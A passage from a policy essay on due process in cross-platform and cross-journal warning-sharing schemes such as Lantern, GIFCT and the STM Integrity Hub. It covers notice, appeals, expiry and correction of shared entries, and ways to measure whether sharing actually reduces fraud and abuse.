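If the review supports the warning, the venue should tell the person before it decides, unless there is a good reason to wait. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act is a useful template for this notice, although it requires notice only by the time a restriction takes effect. The platform must explain what it has restricted and for how long, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which law or rule the person broke, and how to appeal.

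The notice does not always have to reveal who sent the warning. The Act requires a platform to name whoever reported the content only if strictly necessary. In *Fair Moderation Process*, Husovec (2024) suggests asking whether the accused need the name to defend themselves. Someone accused of defamation has to know whose reputation is at stake, while someone accused of posting a child abuse image usually does not need to know who reported it. By the same test, an author accused of duplicate submission needs to know which other journal has her manuscript so she can show she withdrew it.

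The Act does less to help people discover that a warning came from another company. A platform that investigates after receiving a Lantern signal could probably tell the user that it acted on its own initiative, which the Act allows as an explanation. However, Husovec gives importing a blacklist as an example of a change that a platform must explain to each affected user, so a platform that imported another's list and demoted everything on it could not simply announce a general change to its ranking.

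A paper mill usually supplies the email addresses on its manuscripts, so a journal that sends a notice only to those addresses may be asking the mill whether the authors are genuine. Koomey would never have seen such a notice. Editors should look up each author's address independently, for example on a university website, and ask whether the person agreed to be an author.

The accused person can usually respond in writing, and may have a simple answer, such as a withdrawal letter or proof that somebody stole the account. COPE already has editors ask the author first in most cases. Yentis warns that sharing suspicions can lead other journals to reject papers without good reason.

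The author who commented on van Rossum's 2024 article about the STM Integrity Hub wanted the same protection. The author suspected that a journal had run the Hub's duplicate check on one of their papers, and wrote that people on any list of offenders should be "appropriately informed and given an opportunity to disagree". Van Rossum's assurance that the Hub compares only manuscripts still under review does not address this objection. The author wrote back that people could end up on "an official or unofficial offenders list" without knowing.

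This request was justified. The Hub's watch list of email addresses is small compared with what publishers could build, but an honest researcher whose address is on it by mistake has no reason to complain until she knows about it. Her papers may take longer or be rejected, which happens to everyone.

### When notice can wait

Notifying a suspected user immediately can endanger a victim. In one case the Tech Coalition describes, Meta identified a 13-year-old girl in Brazil who appeared to have abused her infant sibling during a live session on another platform. Meta alerted the authorities and shared signals through Lantern. Brazilian police intervened during a live call and protected the infant. If another company had first told the girl of its suspicions, she might have moved to a service the police were not watching.

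A venue can also delay notice if telling a suspect would lead them to destroy evidence or warn the rest of a network. But the need to keep detection methods secret seldom justifies sending no notice, because the venue can leave those details out. For example, a journal can tell an author that her images match those in another paper without revealing how it searched.

The Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts an account to give the user its reasons no later than the date the restriction begins, with three exceptions. The platform doesn't have to give reasons if it lacks the user's electronic contact details, or if the user sends "deceptive high-volume commercial content", as spam bots do. If it is acting on an official order, separate rules apply that can allow a delay. A platform that wants to watch a suspect without alerting them therefore has to leave the account unrestricted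 in the meantime, or obtain an order.

Any delay should have a recorded reason, a named person who approved it, and a date for someone else to review it. Otherwise a short delay for an investigation can easily become permanent secrecy.

### Penalties that end

A venue that decides to act has to consider the person's wider record as well as the offence. Article 23 of the Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable time. Platforms must consider the number of illegal items, their share of the person's posts, their seriousness and, if possible, the person's intent. The share matters for researchers too. A prolific author with three bad papers out of 300 might have been unlucky with co-authors, but that explanation is much less plausible for someone whose only three papers are all bad.

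Article 23 does not stop platforms from closing accounts permanently under their own rules, but a fixed term is a sensible default for a shared warning because old information can quickly become misleading. In one test, Mohasel Arjomandi ranked papers by how often their journals had retracted work up to September 2023. Journals later retracted 6.8% of the top 1,000. When he repeated the ranking four months later, after a wave of retractions had passed, journals retracted only one of the top 1,000. The Tech Coalition also wants companies to prioritise signals about recent events, since older ones often concern activity that companies have already dealt with.

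An expiry date also limits the damage from unnoticed mistakes. The entry should disappear from every member's copy on that date unless the first venue reviews the case and has a reason to renew it.

### Appeals and corrections

Someone who did not make the original decision should hear an appeal. arXiv provides part of this protection when it imposes one-year bans for unchecked AI output. According to heise online, a moderator must confirm each documented violation before arXiv imposes the ban, and the author can appeal.

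Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to appeal a platform's decision to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the appeal. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and costs the user little or nothing. Its decision does not bind the platform, but if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses.

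Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 to 23, and a journal choosing which papers to publish is probably outside the Act altogether. Where the Act does apply, people may still struggle to get an explanation. A dress shop owner in the Netherlands, one of the users the BBC interviewed, lost her business account in April 2025. Meta restored it only after the BBC asked about her case, then suspended her personal account five minutes after she celebrated its return.

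Tech Against Terrorism, which advises platforms on countering terrorist material, recommends that they let users add information in their defence and prioritise the appeals with the greatest potential effect on human rights. An appeal from someone who has lost access to a bank account or a cancer support group should come before one from someone who lost a single post.

A successful appeal also has to correct the list. Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of images that its software removes automatically. Users appealed against 215 of the removals and won 98% of the time, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank, so the software kept removing it. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta took the cartoon out only when the case reached the Board.

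About 210 successful appeals should have been enough to show that the entry was wrong. The Oversight Board recommended that frequent reversals trigger an immediate review of the entry. Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was starting to test a tool that uses appeals to find such mistakes.

Correcting an entry is harder when several companies share it. The American digital rights group CDT (2022) pointed out that it was unclear whether Meta's bank included the hashes that GIFCT's members share. If a mistaken hash spread that way, a user who won an appeal at one company would have to appeal again at the next, and might not know which companies had the hash.

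The operator of a list therefore has to send each correction to everyone who received the entry. Article 19 of the EU's GDPR already requires an organisation that corrects or deletes personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Each recipient should then reopen any decision that relied on the entry, because deleting the entry does not automatically restore an account or get a rejected manuscript reconsidered.

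### How existing arrangements measure up

The table compares what each arrangement itself requires, and individual members may do more.

| Step | Lantern | GIFCT's hashes | COPE's guidance for editors | STM Integrity Hub | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the evidence | Staff confirm a breach and tag the signal | Labels for the type of content | Facts only, with no judgement of guilt | Similarity details and colour ratings | Suspension under Article 23 only for "manifestly illegal" content |
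| Review it independently | Every recipient must investigate | Left to each member | Left to the editors | Left to each publisher | Qualified staff must supervise appeals |
| Notify the person | Left to each company | Left to each member | Usually, before contacting other editors | Left to each publisher | Required, with reasons |
| Hear the person first | Left to each company | Left to each member | Usually | Left to each publisher | A warning before suspension under Article 23 |
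| Set an end date | Limits on how long signals stay | Deleting old hashes is optional | No | Manuscript data go after a decision | "Reasonable period" for Article 23 suspensions |
| Allow an appeal | To the company that acted | To the member that acted | No | Left to each publisher | To the platform, then an outside body |
| Correct every recipient | Only the uploader can delete a signal | The uploader may delete a disputed hash | No | Left to each publisher | Platforms must reverse their own mistakes only |

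Lantern is strongest on the early steps, where two companies have to examine the evidence before anyone loses an account, and weaker on the later ones. In its assessment of the programme, BSR warned that companies might not explain their actions well enough for users to appeal, or might be slow to delete a mistaken signal. It also warned that users could face penalties "without notice" for what they had done on another platform, and that the harm could grow as several companies acted on the same signal.

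The Tech Coalition replied that it had implemented nine of BSR's 19 recommendations and was pursuing or studying the other ten. Lantern participants can now comment on each other's signals, so a company that clears somebody can tell the uploader. But the signal stays until the uploader removes it. Lantern could fix this by hiding a disputed signal from everyone until the uploader reviews it again.

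COPE's guidance does the most to ensure that an accused person can speak early, and the Digital Services Act does the most for people who want to appeal. Neither provides for telling other venues when someone has been cleared. COPE's editors could easily do this, since each writes to only a few colleagues and could email them again.

### Matching the procedure to the penalty

Venues facing mass fraud may reasonably object that they cannot give everyone a hearing. According to van Rossum, the Hub's check found in 2024 that more than 1% of manuscripts were duplicates. At the Hub's present volume of 200,000 manuscripts a month, that rate would produce more than 2,000 matches a month. A platform that left a sexual deepfake online until it had heard from the uploader would also seriously wrong the victim.

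But most of these cases don't need a full hearing. Husovec agrees, to a limited extent, with the view that procedural rights should depend on how severe the consequences are, with highly structured procedures for closing an account and lighter ones for labelling a post. The same principle suggests a scale for shared warnings:

| What the second venue does | What it needs first | What it owes the person | How long it lasts |
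|---|---|---|---|
| Looks more closely | A warning with its source and grade | Nothing, if the check finds no problem | Until the check is complete |
| Holds a manuscript or post | A match that staff have confirmed | Prompt notice and a chance to answer | Days or weeks |
| Rejects or removes one item | Evidence that would stand without the warning | Reasons, and an appeal afterwards | That item only |
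| Suspends a person | Serious or repeated misuse, and proof of identity | A hearing first, except in an emergency, and an independent appeal | A fixed term |
| Shares a person's name | A finding after a hearing | A list of recipients, and an outside appeal | No longer than the suspension |

Under this scale, a platform can remove a sexual deepfake at once and hear the uploader's side later. It can also suspend an account immediately if someone is in danger, as long as it holds a hearing soon afterwards. It should not share the uploader's name with other companies that quickly unless they need it to protect someone.

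Venues can keep the staff time manageable by reserving hearings for people who contest a serious penalty. If a full hearing takes ten hours of staff time, giving one to everybody behind the 2,580 flags in the example of 100,000 submissions would take 25,800 hours, or about 15 people's work for a year. If a reviewer first spends 15 minutes on each flag, the reviews take 645 hours and leave 1,569 flags. If one in ten of the people behind those remaining flags asks for a hearing, the hearings add about 1,570 hours. The total is a little more than one person's work for a year.

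The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but many fraudsters do not defend themselves, as the pharmacology journal's editor found when he demanded raw data. Platforms can also have fewer accounts to deal with than the objection implies. The Tech Coalition says Lantern's participants reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of shared signals. That averages between three and four accounts a day for each of the 26 companies that reported results, although the largest must have handled far more.

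A journal can reject a manuscript if its authors don't respond, because it cannot publish work that nobody will vouch for. But their silence doesn't justify putting them on a shared list, since some of them may be people like Koomey, who never knew the manuscript existed.

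## Measuring whether sharing reduces misuse

Hearings and second reviews take staff time, and even a careful scheme will sometimes harm innocent people. Members can justify that time and harm only if sharing reduces misuse overall. STM and the Tech Coalition both publish results, but their figures are mostly counts of what members caught.

### What the Integrity Hub caught

*An Industry-Wide Effort to Ensure Research Integrity* (Arturo, 2024) reports that a task force preparing the Hub estimated that up to 4% of submissions were duplicates. In May 2024, van Rossum put the rate at just over 1% of 20,000 manuscripts a month, or a little more than 200. The Hub covered only about 150 journals then, so it probably missed many other duplicates.

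PLOS has given the fullest account of what happened after the alerts. *PLOS One* began using the duplicate check in December 2023, and the other PLOS journals followed in March 2024. Over four and a half months, the Hub alerted PLOS to 209 duplicates involving 22 journals. Staff investigated them, set aside the false positives and rejected 150 manuscripts (72%) without sending them to reviewers. No author appealed successfully. Arturo does not say how many of the other 59 alerts were false.

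PLOS also tried the Hub's paper-mill tools. It rejected 75% of the submissions they flagged, published 4% and was still monitoring 20%. Of the flagged submissions it had decided on, PLOS rejected about 95%. But journals reject most submissions anyway. Springer Nature's *Research Integrity* reports 3.1 million submissions and 539,000 published articles in 2025, so roughly 83% of submissions did not lead to an article. PLOS would need to publish its rejection rate for unflagged submissions to show how much the flags added.

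STM reported in September 2025 that publishers across the Hub were screening 125,000 papers a month and intercepting about 1,000 (0.8%) for suspected paper-mill activity. In June 2026, it again reported about 1,000 interceptions, but out of 200,000 papers (0.5%). The June sheet has new numbers for papers, publishers and tools but still cites data from September 2025, so STM may not have updated the interception figure. If the figure is current, the new members may receive fewer fakes or use fewer of the checks, or mills may have learned to pass the checks.

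Even 1,000 correct interceptions could be a small share of the fakes. The lowest estimate Wittau and colleagues cite is that 2% of submissions are fake. At that rate, 200,000 papers would include 4,000 fakes, and the Hub's members would be stopping at most a quarter of them. They would have caught some of those with their own software anyway.

### The evidence STM hoped to have by 2026

In his 2024 article, van Rossum wrote that in two years he hoped to report that publishers' data showed the Hub was helping them stop problems "at the gate", and that retractions were falling relative to the number of problematic submissions caught in advance. He also hoped that publishers would eventually receive fewer suspicious manuscripts.

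The interception counts partly meet the first of these hopes, but STM's 2026 reports do not give the ratio of retractions to interceptions. In January, STM wrote that shared infrastructure "is delivering results", and its main evidence was the number of organisations taking part. A reader commenting on the Times Higher Education article about it asked for independently checked evidence because the sources were "biased, self-interested". On STM's page about the Hub in use, the head of research integrity at IOP Publishing says that reviews which once took hours now take moments, which saves time but does not show that fewer fakes get through.

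The June summary from STM gives 1,715 retractions for 2020 and 2,227 for 2025, but no figures for interceptions in either year. Comparing those two years is a poor guide to the trend because retractions reached a record in 2023 and the count for 2025 may be incomplete. Better data may appear at STM's next integrity meeting, on 8 and 9 December 2026, which will include a session for publishers' case studies.

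Springer Nature, an active member of the Hub, publishes figures that come closer to measuring whether sharing reduces misuse. It retracted 2,923 papers in 2024 and 1,462 in 2025, while submissions rose from 2.3 million to 3.1 million. Most of the retracted papers were old, so these totals are a poor measure of recent screening. A fairer comparison counts only papers retracted in the year they were published or the year after. These fell by 44%, from 1,126 in 2024 to 628 in 2025.

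This is encouraging, but Springer Nature does not attribute it to the Hub. The company has its own screening software, and its integrity director told Times Higher Education that his team had tripled in size in recent years. A publisher that investigates fewer old complaints will also retract fewer papers.

### More interceptions, the same number of fakes

The ratio van Rossum chose could improve without any reduction in fraud. Suppose paper mills send 100 fake papers a month to journals in a sharing scheme, and journals outside the scheme publish every fake that the members reject. Suppose also that the members eventually retract a quarter of the fakes they publish.

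| Per month | Before sharing | After sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that members intercept | 40 | 80 |
| Fakes that members publish | 60 | 20 |
| Fakes that outside journals publish | 40 | 80 |
| All published fakes | 100 | 100 |
| Members' later retractions | 15 | 5 |
| Retractions per interception | 0.38 | 0.06 |

The members' interceptions double and their retractions fall by two thirds, yet readers still face 100 fakes a month. In practice, some of the refused papers would never be published, and others would appear in journals that few people read or that universities do not count. If only half of the refused papers were published elsewhere, sharing would cut the total from 80 to 60. The members could not tell from their own figures which case they were in, because those figures would be the same in both.

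The ratio also improves if members wrongly reject more honest papers, because each one counts as an interception.

### What Lantern's totals mean

According to the Tech Coalition, Lantern's participants shared 2,047,982 signals up to the end of 2025 and reported 353,806 enforcement actions as a result. The yearly figures below come from its *Lantern Transparency Report 2023*, *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and Lantern report for 2025. The first row includes a two-year pilot.

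| Period | Signals shared | Accounts acted on | Pieces of content | Web addresses | Companies reporting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2023 | 768,044 | 30,989 | 1,293 | 389 | Several |
| 2024 | 296,336 | 102,082 | 7,048 | 135,077 | 10 |
| 2025 | 983,602 | 31,504 | 17,778 | 27,646 | 26 |
| Total | 2,047,982 | 164,575 | 26,119 | 163,112 | |

Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*, which covers all of the coalition's work, instead gives 27,646 pieces of content and 17,778 web addresses for 2025. It evidently has the two labels swapped, because companies would otherwise have acted on more content in 2025 than in all three years combined. With the numbers the other way round, as in the Lantern report, every column adds up.

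Dividing all the actions by all the signals gives 17%, but this is not a success rate. The ratio fell from 82% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, although Lantern did not become ten times less effective. Another ratio suggests that it improved. Companies shared 52,761 pieces of account information in 2024 and only 6,941 in 2025, so the number of accounts acted on per account signal rose from 1.9 to 4.5.

These ratios swing so much because the actions do not correspond one to one with the signals. During the pilot, web addresses from the file-sharing service MEGA led Meta to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts. A correct hash of a picture that nobody posts again leads to no action. Companies that join later can search old signals, so an action may result from a signal shared in an earlier year. The actions also vary in severity. In 2024, 123,044 of them blocked users from sending a link,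 and each counts as much as closing an offender's account.

The Tech Coalition calls its figures a minimum because reporting is voluntary and companies leave out signals that match accounts they have already removed. The figures may undercount useful actions, but they also include any accounts that companies closed by mistake and later restored.

One small trial did produce a proper success rate. A platform noticed offenders repeatedly opening new accounts, posting abuse material and telling people to contact them under particular usernames on a second platform. It confirmed the usernames and sent them directly to the second platform, which investigated and took action on 73.5% of them. The Tech Coalition does not say how many usernames there were. They were also unusually good leads, since the offenders had advertised them. It is also not known how many of the offenders opened another account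 afterwards, as they had on the first platform.

The Tech Coalition plans to collect results throughout the year instead of through an annual survey, and to record signals that match something a company has already dealt with. If companies also recorded the signals they investigated without finding anything, the coalition could calculate a success rate for each type of signal.

### Extremists and platforms with similar rules

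In *Safe Havens for Hate*, Tamar Mitts, who teaches international affairs at Columbia University, uses data on 114 militant and hate groups across 67 platforms to study where these groups go when platforms act alike and when they do not. According to *Whack-a-Mole No More* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), Mitts found that the groups look for a platform that tolerates their material and still has a large audience, rather than just going wherever the rules are weakest. Many use several platforms at once. Mitts says in *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem* (Wang, 2025) that they organise on small, permissive platforms and post milder material on large ones to reach more people.

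When several platforms adopted similarly strict rules, the groups found it harder to keep official accounts and platforms were more likely to ban them. This supports the idea that coordination leaves groups fewer platforms to move to. But the groups also began spreading their material through unofficial accounts, which is displacement to another method.

Mitts measured a platform's strictness by counting the types of content that its written rules prohibit. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that some platforms have long lists of rules that they hardly enforce. The data also appear to leave out gaming platforms and messaging services such as WhatsApp, where some of the groups may have gone.

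Platforms can also adopt similar rules without sharing information such as hashes, and a platform can act on its own when a banned group arrives. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025) gives the example of TamTam, a messaging app outside GIFCT. In late 2022, TamTam removed more than a dozen channels linked to the white supremacist Terrorgram Collective after users began moving there from Telegram. Mitts's research is therefore better evidence for closing gaps between platforms' rules than for any particular database. She also warns that aligned moderation can give a few companies too much power over speech.

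### How to test a sharing scheme

A sound test would stagger when venues join. Suppose 60 journals want to use the Hub. Evaluators could randomly divide them into six groups of ten and start one group every two months. Each month, they would compare the journals that had started with those still waiting. A new chatbot or general growth in suspected paper-mill output would affect both groups. The Hub grew from more than 35 publishers to more than 50 in nine months, so STM has enough newcomers to do this.

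The Hub could also screen the waiting journals' manuscripts but hold back each alert until the editor had recorded a provisional decision. The editor would still receive the alert before publication. A confirmed fake would count as stopped by the Hub only if the editor had been about to accept it, since those already rejected would have failed anyway.

Companies already have to wait for vetting and training before they can use Lantern, so the Tech Coalition could draw lots to decide which of several equally prepared companies starts first. Nobody should hold back a warning about child abuse for an experiment.

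A staggered rollout can give misleading results if misuse moves to journals that have not yet joined. For example, if every journal published ten fakes before the rollout, the half that joined first might now publish five each while the rest publish 15 because paper mills have switched to them. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the Hub had prevented ten fakes per journal, although the total had not changed. Evaluators could reduce this problem by introducing the alerts to all participating journals in one field at a time, which would leave mills that specialise in that field fewer alternatives.

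Evaluators would also have to look outside the scheme. For journals, this means keeping the titles and abstracts of flagged manuscripts for several years and searching for published versions, as Wittau and colleagues did. A matching search for rejected manuscripts that nobody had flagged would provide a baseline. The Hub deletes manuscript data once a journal decides on a submission, so STM would need new terms for authors whose papers were in the study. For platforms, an independent auditor could check whether a sample of shared links and hashes appeared on services outside the scheme.

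Such searches miss papers that a mill has thoroughly rewritten. Evaluators should also draw random samples of published papers from journals inside and outside the scheme, and have specialists examine them without knowing which group each paper came from. They would need about 2,300 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in fakes from 2% to 1%, and more if fakes cluster in particular journals. That is a lot of expert work, though it is about 2% of what the Hub screens in a month.

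Auditing the flags themselves would be cheaper. If specialists checked 400 randomly chosen flags and found 40 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, give or take three percentage points. They should also check some unflagged items, because a scheme can have a very low error rate if it flags only the most obvious cases.

Successful appeals are the easiest outcome to count. Lantern's participants must already offer appeals, remove signals that no longer apply and notify the Tech Coalition, so the Coalition could ask them to state when a removal followed an appeal. But a low count can mean either that there were few mistakes or that few people knew how to object, and BSR raised the second possibility as a risk for Lantern. None of 150 rejections at PLOS led to a successful appeal, which is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 2%, and Arturo does not report how many authors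 appealed. Schemes should therefore publish how many people they notified, how many appealed and how many won.
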